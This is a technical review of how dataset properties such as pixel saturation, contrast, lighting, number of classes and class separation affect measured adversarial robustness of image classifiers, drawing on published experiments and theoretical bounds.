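| Dataset variant | Undefended network, clean accuracy | Adversarially trained network, clean accuracy | Adversarially trained network, robust accuracy |
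|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 and 1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothing 5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothing 8 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 64 | 89.6 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
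| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 and 1 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

At saturation level 16, the photographs look garish, but an undefended network still classifies 92.9% of them correctly. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is within half a percentage point of its clean accuracy. The attack changes only 1.6% of this network's predictions, compared with 56.4% on the original images, so nearly all its remaining errors also occur without the attack.

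Saturation lowered the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 85.4% to 79.9%. This is probably because it pushes bright values closer together, and dark values too, while spreading out those in the middle. At level 16, original values of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.97 and 0.99, so an attacker can now erase a difference that was previously too large to erase. Undefended networks also lose accuracy, but only from level 64 upwards.

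Network size does not explain the result, because robust accuracy also rose in a CIFAR-10 network one sixteenth as wide, from 35.0% on the original images to 65.0% at saturation level 16. A more serious concern is that ten-step PGD is a weak attack by current standards. Networks trained on strongly saturated images may also learn the kind of threshold filter that Tramèr and Boneh found in MNIST networks, which can leave PGD without a useful gradient. The 79.4% may therefore be too high. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the guarantee for rounded MNIST does not depend on any attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still lists this sensitivity as a "critical finding", but the figures come from 2019 networks, and the experiment is worth repeating with AutoAttack and current networks.

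The best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table rose by about 30 points between 2018 and 2024. Saturating images raised measured robust accuracy by more than that, even though it adds no information to them. A difference of a few points between two datasets is therefore not evidence that one subject is harder to defend than the other, unless the datasets have similar pixel values.

### A harder dataset can be easier to defend

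Researchers often replace MNIST with Fashion-MNIST because its pictures of clothes are harder to classify. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that shows only the outlines of the clothes, made with a standard edge detector. They trained and attacked networks on both, with the same settings as for MNIST.

| Dataset | Undefended network, clean accuracy | Adversarially trained network, clean accuracy | Adversarially trained network, robust accuracy |
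|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7 | 81.2 | 65.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines only | 88.3 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

The outlines contain less information, and an undefended network does worse on them, but they are much easier to defend because every pixel is either black or white. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11.5 points on the original pictures and by only about one point on the outlines. Ding and colleagues conclude that a new dataset has to be "harder in the right way". A tester who chose the outline version because it was "harder than MNIST" would again get high scores from weak defences.

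These robust accuracies apply to an attacker who alters the finished black-and-white image. An attacker who can alter the photograph before the edge detector runs has other options, such as a faint change that makes an edge appear or disappear, so the table doesn't support putting an edge detector in front of a classifier. An attacker who can alter an image before it is saturated also has other options.

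### Two explanations that fall short

Saturation moves pixel values towards the ends of the allowed range, which leaves the attacker less room to change them. A pixel at 0.5 can go up or down by ε, but a pixel at 1 can only go down. Across thousands of pixels, this makes the volume of allowed changes around a fully saturated CIFAR-10 image smaller than around an original one by a factor of about 2²⁹⁸⁸.

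Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the attack push pixel values below 0 and above 1, which gives every image the same volume of allowed changes. If the smaller volume had protected the saturated images, their robust accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it barely changed. It stayed at 79.4% at level 16 and fell from 79.7% to 79.4% for fully saturated images. The largest drop was on rounded MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. Harmful changes point in particular directions, so removing a vast number of other directions does little to stop them.

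Saturation also increases the distance between images of different classes, and across most of the variants, larger distances went with higher robust accuracy. But robust accuracies still differed when Ding and colleagues matched the distances by reducing the contrast of the original and rounded digits. At one matched distance, robust accuracy was 89.6% on smoothed digits, 94.9% on reduced-contrast original digits and 98.5% on reduced-contrast rounded digits.

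The shrunken rounded digits had only two pixel values, 0.105 and 0.895, which differ by more than twice the attacker's budget of 0.3, so a network can still recover each pixel's original value after an attack. The average distance between classes does not measure this gap, because a smoothed digit can be just as far from its neighbours and still have many grey pixels that the attacker can push either way. The paper does not give a complete explanation.

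### Thresholding and the number of training images

If every pixel starts at one of two values and an attack changes each pixel by less than half the gap between them, rounding to the nearer value undoes the attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed two simplified kinds of data and used this fact to explain why photographs may need more training images than digits do.

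In the Gaussian model, each class has a template of d numbers, one for each pixel, and the template of one class is the negative of the other's. An image is a template plus random noise in every pixel. The noise is set so that a learner needs only one training image to reach 99% clean accuracy. To reach 99% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, the number of images it needs grows as ε²√d, so with four times as many pixels, it needs about twice as many images. Better training methods cannot remove this requirement, because with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d images, every method has a robust error of about one half.

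In the proof, the learner's best estimate of each template value is still close to zero after a few noisy examples, so an attacker with a small budget can subtract the whole estimate from the image. The training data then gives no way to tell the two classes apart from what remains. With more examples, the estimates become too large for the attacker to cancel.

In their Bernoulli model, each pixel is either −1 or +1 and agrees with the class template slightly more often than not. A classifier that only sums weighted pixels again needs many more images to become robust. But if it first replaces every pixel with its sign, this removes any perturbation with ε below 1, and one training image is again enough. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, that limit is 0.5, which is above the customary MNIST budget of 0.3.

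Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more training images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, their network resisted nearly every attack on its training images but only 47% of attacks on new ones.

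They also replaced the first layer of a network with two fixed filters:

max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε))

The first works like the filters that Tramèr and Boneh describe, and the second responds only to pixels that are nearly white. On MNIST, this layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed. With ε = 0.1, it gave close to the best robustness then known, even without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it made no noticeable difference. Both results fit the theory, since CIFAR-10, unlike MNIST, has no gap between two groups of pixel values where a threshold could go.

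The results of Ding and colleagues are consistent with this. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 90.3% on its training images and 43.2% on new ones. At saturation level 16, the figures were 99.9% and 79.4%, so the improvement was much larger on new images. But they also found that robust accuracy grew differently with training set size on rounded MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10, even though both have only two pixel values, so the subject of the pictures matters too.

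The leading CIFAR-10 models rely on synthetic images, which also suggests that the number of training images affects robust accuracy. A tester who compares two datasets should therefore match their sizes or expect models trained on the larger one to look more robust.

### Rounding pixel values as a defence

If black-and-white images are easier to defend, a designer might round every incoming image to a few pixel values and classify the result. This defence is called pixel discretization. It differs from training on a saturated dataset because the attacker changes the image before the rounding. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on five datasets. With k allowed levels, the rule is

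new value = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

Rounding to two levels sends every value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1. Rounding masks the gradient, so plain PGD would stall. Chen and colleagues avoided this with an attack that uses the real rounding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The table gives their results, in percentages, for undefended networks with no rounding and with two levels. None of these networks was trained on rounded images.

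| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy, no rounding | Clean accuracy, two levels | Robust accuracy, no rounding | Robust accuracy, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.17 | 98.76 | 0.00 | 75.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 91.18 | 77.18 | 0.00 | 38.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 95.01 | 38.30 | 4.20 | 18.05 |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 97.35 | 61.91 | 7.83 | 32.12 |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 94.50 | 50.80 | 27.50 | 24.40 |

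MNIST is the only dataset on which the network keeps almost all its clean accuracy and gains a lot of robustness. The budgets and the number of attack steps differ between rows, so the relevant comparison is the change within each row rather than robust accuracy across datasets.

Rounding helped even less for networks that already had adversarial training. On MNIST, it raised robust accuracy from 92.72% to 97.32%. With the best number of levels, accuracy rose from 45.50% to 47.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.34% to 76.65% on GTSRB. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell slightly. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the allowed colours to suit each dataset, by taking the most common pixel values or by grouping similar ones. This worked better on Fashion-MNIST but didn't change the overall pattern.

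For photographs, no set of rounding levels is both far enough apart to stop an attacker from pushing a pixel from one level to the next and close enough together to keep the detail that the network needs. MNIST allows both because few of its pixels are grey. In a typical MNIST image, the attacker can change the rounded value of only about 47 of the 784 pixels. In a typical CIFAR-10 image, with 300 allowed colours, the attacker can produce about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded images.

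For MNIST, Chen and colleagues could prove that an answer was safe by checking every rounded image the attacker might produce. They proved this for 96.43% of the test images at ε = 0.1, but for only 4.31% at the customary 0.3, mostly because there were too many possible images to check. Their attacks at 0.3 still failed on most images.

### Contrast and a fixed budget

Low contrast helps an attacker because it makes a change of a given size larger relative to the differences between pixel values in the image. Suppose we halve the contrast of every image around mid-grey, so that x becomes 0.5 + 0.5(x − 0.5). A classifier for these images can double the contrast again and pass the result to a classifier f built for the originals, but this also doubles the attacker's change from δ to 2δ. Apart from small effects at the ends of the pixel range, halving the contrast is therefore equivalent to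 doubling the attacker's budget.

Dimming works the same way. If a photograph has a quarter of the normal brightness, the differences between its pixels are a quarter as large, and ε = 8/255 has the same effect as 32/255 would at normal brightness. Many networks rescale each image to a standard brightness and contrast before classifying it, but this cannot help, because the attack is already in the image and rescaling amplifies it along with everything else.

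Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested contrast directly by training separate networks on half-, normal- and double-contrast versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also varied image size. They did not use adversarial training, though in some tests they first compressed or smoothed the images as a simple defence. The attack budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255.

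On MNIST, the three undefended networks, one each for half-contrast, normal and double-contrast images, had almost the same clean accuracy, between 97.97% and 98.44%. Under attack at ε = 2/255, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others, and the normal network was 2 to 4 points less accurate than the double-contrast one. Under FGSM at 16/255, the half-contrast network's gap grew to 33 points. Higher contrast also mostly improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

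There were exceptions at large budgets. In several CIFAR-10 tests at 16/255, the double-contrast network did worse than the normal one. Doubling the contrast clips values that would fall below 0 or above 1, so it isn't quite the reverse of halving it. Pan and Zufelt suggest that too much contrast destroys useful detail. On ImageNet, all the undefended networks scored below 5% under attack, and Pan and Zufelt sensibly drew no conclusion from the differences.

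Chen and colleagues removed every GTSRB photograph with an average pixel value below 50 out of 255, because signs in such dark pictures are hard to make out and easier to attack. The scaling argument supports the claim that they are easier to attack. Chen and colleagues measured their 74.34% robust accuracy on GTSRB without these photographs, so a tester who keeps them should expect a lower score from the same network. The dark photographs are among the most relevant for testing a sign reader that has to work at night.

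### Gamma correction as a stand-in for lighting

To imitate differences in exposure, Ding and colleagues applied gamma correction to CIFAR-10, a standard way of brightening or darkening a picture:

new value = x^γ

Raising pixel values between 0 and 1 to the power γ brightens the image when γ is below 1 and darkens it when γ is above 1, while values of exactly 0 and 1 don't change. For example, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.66 at γ = 0.6 and 0.38 at γ = 1.4. When separate networks were trained and attacked at γ = 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the clean accuracy of undefended networks stayed almost constant, but both the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied considerably.

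Gamma correction changes the difference between two pixel values, while the attacker's perturbation budget stays fixed. Two dark pixels at 0.1 and 0.2 end up 0.13 apart at γ = 0.6 and 0.065 apart at γ = 1.4, so the budget is twice as large relative to the gap in the darker version. The effect is reversed for two bright pixels at 0.8 and 0.9, which end up 0.064 apart at γ = 0.6 and 0.131 apart at γ = 1.4. Whether brightening helps a dataset therefore depends on whether its useful detail is in the shadows or the highlights.

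The experiment shows that an exposure setting can change a benchmark's score even when the scenes are identical. It is much weaker evidence about real lighting, because gamma correction applies one curve to every pixel and software can reverse it, apart from rounding. A setting sun, by contrast, lights one side of an object, casts shadows and shifts the colours. In the dark, a camera compensates with a longer exposure, which blurs movement, or with higher sensitivity, which adds noise. Detail too faint for the sensor to register is lost, which may lower even the best achievable clean accuracy. The networks were also trained and tested at the same γ, so the experiment doesn't show how a network trained on daytime images would perform at night.

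### Networks that meet unfamiliar light

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) tested networks under a change of lighting. The thesis sorted photographs from the ten largest sign classes in GTSRB by brightness, treating the dark ones as night and the bright ones as day. It then trained networks on the dark group and tested them on the bright group. Nobody attacked the test images, so the scores measure clean accuracy under a change of lighting rather than robust accuracy under attack. Similar experiments used SVHN and differences in contrast. The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over five trials.

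| Trained on → tested on | Undefended | Adversarially trained with PGD | Best result with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, dark → bright | 65.0 | 67.6 | 82.0 |
| GTSRB, low → high contrast | 67.0 | 69.5 | 78.8 |
| SVHN, bright → dark | 33.3 | 30.6 | 68.2 |
| SVHN, low → high contrast | 35.2 | 32.9 | 62.1 |

Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave little or no protection against a change of light. It gained 2.6 points on dark-to-bright traffic signs and lost 2.7 on SVHN. These results may understate what such training can do, because Robey used a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs. Still, there is no reason to expect much from the usual budget, because going from night to day changes nearly every pixel by far more than 8/255, and in a coordinated way that a per-pixel limit does not describe.

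The last column comes from three related methods that train on artificial changes of light. A generator G first learns to turn dark images into bright ones from two unmatched collections, with no need for the same sign in both. A setting δ controls the result. Training then follows the same pattern as adversarial training, with G in place of added noise:

min over θ of the average, over images x and labels y, of [ max over δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

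One method searches for the worst δ by trying random values, and another by following the gradient. The third trains on a random assortment of values without searching, and it reached 82.0% on the signs. All three had an advantage over the other networks because the generator had learned from bright training images that weren't used to train the others. The comparison shows that such images are useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The 82.0% also doesn't show that the network would resist an attacker, because the test didn't include one.

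Newer collections use controlled photography instead of sorting images by brightness or simulating brightness changes. *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the older method of simulation, multiplying the pixel values of 50,000 ImageNet pictures by 24 factors and capping the results at 255. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduces ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures, taken with the room light on or off and with many camera settings.

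Those photographs show a monitor, which gives off its own light, so the room's lighting affects them less. A successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), both collections include photographs of each scene at 27 combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, as well as on automatic exposure. They are far better evidence about real light than gamma correction, but they too measure how well a model handles natural changes, without an attacker.

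### Attacks in real light

An attacker can fool a model by changing the lighting in an image. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes a method that adjusts several simulated light sources at once until a vision-language model, a system that answers in words about a picture, makes a mistake. The images are meant to look naturally lit. The method does not limit how much each pixel can change, so its results cannot be compared with RobustBench scores.

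Other researchers have measured how light affects printed attacks in rooms and streets. Most use adversarial patches, which are patterns that make a system overlook or misread the object they are attached to. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a test of 30 patches at five light levels, photographed with a phone from several distances and angles. As the light increased, the attacks became less effective and the defences worked better. This is consistent with the idea that dark images are easier to attack, though the cause may be different.

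Other physical tests are harder to interpret:

- In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), an attack on traffic signs weakened as daylight increased. It hid signs from one detector 91.59% of the time at 200 lux (a unit of illumination) and 31.48% at 3,000 lux. The attack consists of fluorescent ink under an ultraviolet lamp, however, and daylight drowns out the glow. The result says little about dark and bright images in general.
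- *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) tried stickers on faces at 30, 130 and 250 lux and mostly found only slight differences. The attackers had designed the stickers with a model of how their appearance changes with the light. Against one face-recognition system, the attack still failed at 250 lux.
- *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that the effect of a patch depends strongly on where in the scene it is. A patch's printed colours, as the camera records them, also vary with the surroundings and the camera.

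In all these tests, the light falls on the attack as well as on the object, and a printed patch cannot be adjusted for each photograph as a digital attack can. More light might weaken a printed patch by washing out its colours, without making the photograph harder to attack pixel by pixel. Test methods also differ widely. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes physical tests as often unsystematic, and runs its own in a laboratory with controlled lighting.

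No one appears to have run the experiment that would settle the question for datasets, which is to photograph the same objects under several kinds of light, train a network on each set of photographs, and attack every network with the same per-pixel budget. ImageNet-ES has suitable photographs but only 2,000 distinct pictures, probably too few to train a robust network from scratch. An easier version would compare the robust accuracy of an existing robust ImageNet classifier on bright and dark photographs of the same pictures. It would have to count only the pictures that the classifier gets right in both kinds of light before any attack, so that errors caused by unfamiliar light aren't attributed to the attack.

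## The number of classes and the distance between them

Contrast and lighting affect robust accuracy by changing the distance between images. The set of classes also affects it, because each extra class gives the attacker another way to cause an error. A decision boundary separates two neighbouring classes and is where the classifier's answer switches from one to the other.

### More classes, more boundaries

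Suppose a classifier computes a score sᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for each of K classes and chooses the class with the highest score. If it correctly assigns an image to class y, the ℓ2 distance from that image to the boundary with class j is

distance to class j = (s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

In a classifier with K classes, an image has K − 1 boundaries between its class and the others, and an attacker only has to cross the nearest one. Suppose a photograph of a cat is 0.9 from the boundary with "truck" and 1.4 from the boundary with "ship". An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 cannot change the classification. If we add the class "dog", with a boundary 0.3 away, the same attacker can. If we add "aeroplane" instead, with a boundary 1.6 away, the smallest distance is still 0.9. Adding a class can reduce the smallest distance but can't increase it.

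Adding classes can make an attack more likely to succeed, even if each class boundary is unlikely to lie within the perturbation budget. If each of the K−1 boundaries around an image independently had a 2% chance of lying within the budget, the share of images out of the attacker's reach would be 0.98^(K−1). That is 98% for two classes, 83% for ten and 14% for a hundred. Real boundaries are not independent, and most classes look nothing like a given image, so the number of similar classes matters more than the total.

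Both calculations also assume that adding classes leaves the old boundaries in place. A network trained from scratch on more classes learns different features and may move every boundary, so geometry alone cannot determine how K affects a trained network.

### A limit that gets stricter as K grows

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit on robustness that applies to every possible classifier and depends on K. It rests on two assumptions:

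- A generator g produces the images. It takes a latent vector z, a list of d independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and turns it into an image g(z).
- The generator is smooth, so similar latent vectors give similar images. Formally, ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂) for some increasing function ω.

Let η be the size of a change to an image, and let t = ω⁻¹(η) be the latent distance that corresponds to it. For any classifier, the share of images whose label some change of size η or less can switch is at least

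Σᵢ [ Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ) ]

Here Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal number is below u, and Φ(aᵢ) is the combined share of all classes except i. If the K classes are equally common, Φ(a) = 1 − 1/K for every class, and the sum becomes

1 − K · (1 − Φ(a + t))

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result about the normal distribution. If a set has probability Φ(a) and we extend it by t in every direction, its probability rises to at least Φ(a + t). Take the set to be all classes except i. The extended set then covers the part of class i from which an attacker can reach another class. With two classes, the other class has probability 50%, and extending it by t = 1 covers at least 68% of class i. With a hundred classes, the others have a combined probability of 99%, and the same extension covers at least 96% of class i.

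The table gives these shares for equally common classes, along with the theorem's limit on the average latent distance to the nearest image with a different label. A typical latent vector with 100 numbers has a length of about 10, so a distance of 1 is a modest change.

| Number of classes | Images within latent distance 1 of a different label (at least) | Average latent distance to a different label (at most) |
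|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.3% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 88.7% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 95.6% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 97.8% | 0.28 |

Going from two classes to ten lowers the limit on average distance by 41%, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by 18%. For at least five equally common classes and t ≥ 1, the paper also gives a looser formula that isolates the effect of K:

share of images ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−t²/2) · e^(−t·√(log(K² / (4π log K))))

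K appears only in the last factor, inside a logarithm and a square root, so its effect is slow. (The published theorem has η in place of t in that factor, but the proof gives t.)

Fawzi and colleagues note that earlier bounds had suggested the opposite, that attacks become harder as K grows. Their own result is an upper bound on robustness, and existing networks are far below it. On CIFAR-10, they calculated that a change of at most 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Changes of 0.2% were enough for an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% for an undefended one. Because the bound is fifty times higher than the result for the adversarially trained network, we cannot infer from it how that network would respond to more classes.

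The theorem also assumes that the generator is smooth. If a wide gap separates the images of different classes, the generator has to jump across it, and the theorem gives no limit for budgets smaller than the jump.

### Experiments with more and fewer classes

The effect of the number of classes is hard to test fairly, because adding classes usually changes other things too. The training set may grow, or each class may get fewer images. Clean accuracy may drop, and the added classes may be unusually hard to classify.

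Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained undefended networks on nested sets of classes from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, starting with the first labels in each dataset and adding the rest in order. They tested each network with four attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and counted only the images it had classified correctly before the attack, so that differences in clean accuracy would not directly affect the score. On all three datasets, robustness fell as classes were added, with some random variation.

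However, the training set grew along with the number of classes, and its size also affects robustness. In the same paper, Sun and colleagues gave undefended networks more training images of the same classes, and robustness first fell and then rose again. A decline after the first few classes could also partly reflect harder classes rather than more of them. CIFAR-10's first two labels, "airplane" and "automobile", are easy to tell apart, while "cat" and "dog", which are harder to tell apart, come fourth and sixth.

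*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) controls for the size of the training set by running its MNIST experiment twice. Nine networks were trained on two to ten digits, first with all available images and then with exactly 10,000, divided equally among the digits. In both runs, robustness under FGSM fell as the number of digits increased. Adding digits increased the total number of images in the first run but left the number per digit roughly constant, while in the second run it reduced the number per digit from 5,000 to 1,000. Therefore, neither a growing total nor a shrinking number per digit can explain both results.

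Li and colleagues chose MNIST because networks reach similar clean accuracy on two digits and on ten. They chose FGSM because a strong attack would have reduced every network's accuracy to near zero. But they too added the classes in a fixed order, starting with 0 and 1, which look very different, so an easy first pair could still account for part of the trend.

The merged-class study by Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, has the best controls. They trained nine networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and varied only the labels. The first network had two labels, "class 1" and "other", the second had "class 1", "class 2" and "other", and so on up to all ten classes. All nine were ResNet-18s, a common medium-sized type, adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The team repeated the experiment with 20 random class orders.

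They also used the same criterion for every network at test time, counting an attack as successful only if it moved a class 1 image into another class or an image from another class into class 1. If a ten-class network mistook a frog for a deer, the mistake counted only if one of those was class 1. The result therefore does not come simply from giving the attacker more boundaries to cross.

Cutting the number of labels from ten to six made little difference to robust accuracy, but cutting it to four or two raised robust accuracy significantly. With ordinary training and no attack, however, more labels slightly improved accuracy on the same question. The table summarizes what each experiment controlled.

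| Experiment | Training images per original class | Total training images | Clean accuracy | Order of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Constant | Grows with K | Counts only images classified correctly before the attack | Fixed |
| Li and colleagues, all images | Roughly constant | Grows with K | Similar for all K | Fixed |
| Li and colleagues, 10,000 images | Falls with K | Constant | Similar for all K | Fixed |
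| Qian and colleagues | Constant | Constant | Not matched | 20 random orders |

In the merged-class study, nine tenths of CIFAR-10 images belong to "other", so a network that labeled every image "other" would score 90% on the full test set under any attack. The two-label network may have scored higher partly because it favored that label. Qian and colleagues describe balancing the two groups in training for their later experiments, but not for this one.

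Those later experiments suggest that some of the benefit is real. The team trained ten two-label networks, one for each class, and combined them to solve the full ten-class problem by taking the answer of the network with the highest score. Under 20-step PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the combination was 63.5% accurate, compared with 61.5% for a single ResNet-18. With a smaller type of network, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 55.4%. However, the combination uses ten times as many parameters, and its designers tested it with their own attacks, before AutoAttack was in common use.

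Comparisons between whole datasets are much weaker evidence. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) compares models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and finds that the SimBA attack needs to add more noise when there are fewer classes. But two other attacks needed larger changes on ImageNet, which has the most classes, than on either CIFAR dataset. ImageNet pictures are also much bigger, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes.

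### When finer labels help

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on how a dataset's properties affect robustness. It reports that splitting a class such as "animal" into "cat" and "dog" may make a model more robust, which seems to contradict the merged-class study. Its main source for this claim is *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020), which found that training with subclass labels raised robust accuracy on both synthetic data and CIFAR-100.

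Sanyal and colleagues argue that finer labels push a network to learn more useful features. To tell breeds of dog apart, it must use details that would be unnecessary if the only label were "dog". In one of their theoretical examples, small clusters of images from one class lie at the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and clusters from another class lie at (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). A straight line can separate the classes perfectly, but it is fragile because it passes about 0.35 from the cluster centres. A staircase that runs halfway between neighbouring clusters stays 0.5 away from all of them. A network trained with only two labels may learn the line, whereas a separate label for each cluster encourages it to learn the boundaries that make up the staircase.

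The survey also cites Shamir and colleagues, who found that the number of pixels an attacker needs to change is proportional to the number of classes. This result does not apply to the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests, which limit the size of the changes rather than the number of pixels changed.

The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the labels used in training from those used in scoring. In the merged-class study, the extra training labels divided "other" into unrelated things such as frogs and trucks, and robustness at telling class 1 from "other" fell. On CIFAR-100, the extra labels divided related things. It's plausible that extra labels help only when they divide related things, but no experiment here compares the two cases directly.

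Merging classes after a network is trained can raise its robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, because if no allowed change moves an image out of "maple", none moves it out of "tree" either. CIFAR-100 comes with its classes sorted into 20 groups of five, so a tester can score the same network both ways with almost no extra work. The tester should run a new attack for the coarse score, since an attack aimed at the groups may be stronger than one aimed at the original classes.

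### How far apart the classes are

The number of boundaries near an image depends on where the other classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. If two images from different classes are less than twice the perturbation budget apart, an attacker can move both to the same point between them, and no classifier can label that point correctly for both.

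They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Dataset | Budget (ε) | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
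| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed twice the budget. This remains true at the larger budget of 0.3 customary for MNIST and at RobustBench's 4/255 for the ImageNet subset. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of SVHN's 73,257 training images because each was either a duplicate with a conflicting label or very noisy. They also had to leave out a few images from Restricted ImageNet, which had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

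They then proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists for any r-separated dataset. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the altered image is less than r from its own class, because that class contains the original. Every other class was at least 2r from the original, so it is still more than r away, and the classifier still assigns the image to the correct class.

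Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but a training set contains only a sample. Real networks generalize poorly from that sample, so they resist far more attacks on their training images than on new ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual loss of clean accuracy in robust networks comes from current training methods, not from the images. They narrowed the gap between training and test images with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. This raised the best robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN and from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10.

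Better training may not always be enough to make a classifier robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes artificial tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists, but a training set may not contain enough information to find it. An accurate classifier is easy to learn in these tasks because the sign of one number always gives the right label. Even a simple linear classifier can be 100% accurate on new data.

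The distances in the table also overstate the useful separation between classes. The ℓ∞ distance between two photographs is the largest difference in any one pixel value, and among 3,072 values there is nearly always one that differs a lot. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example of how little a large distance between classes can protect a model. Images in one class contain a vertical line, and images in the other contain a horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class, by a constant a, and darker by the same amount in the second.

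If a = 0.01, any two pictures from different classes differ by about 1 at some pixel, so a robust classifier exists for budgets up to about 0.5. But a linear classifier can get every picture right by adding up the brightness and ignoring the lines, and an attacker can defeat it by changing each pixel by just over 0.01. For linear classifiers, the relevant distance is between the average images of the two classes, which here differ by only 0.02 per pixel.

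The smallest distance between classes does not predict which dataset is easier to defend. SVHN's smallest distance is less than half of CIFAR-10's, yet adversarial training in the same paper reached 54.2% robust accuracy on SVHN and 43.5% on CIFAR-10 with the same budget and attack. Ding and colleagues also found different robust accuracies on versions of MNIST with matched distances between classes. Xiong and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to measure how far apart the classes in a real dataset are.

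A better measure may be the distance between classes divided by the typical distance within a class. Li and colleagues tested this idea with three datasets of 11 classes each, with the same image size and the same number of images:

- In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs. Two pictures in one class could show completely different scenes, while the same scene appeared in every class, so the ratio was low.
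- In the second, the classes were ordinary ImageNet categories, with a ratio in between.
- In the third, the images were random noise, and each class had its own range of pixel values, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47. This gave the highest ratio.

Robustness under FGSM followed the order of the ratios, and it fell when the team made the ranges of pixel values overlap. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the ratio may not be the cause. But all three have the same number of classes, so that number cannot explain the differences in robustness.

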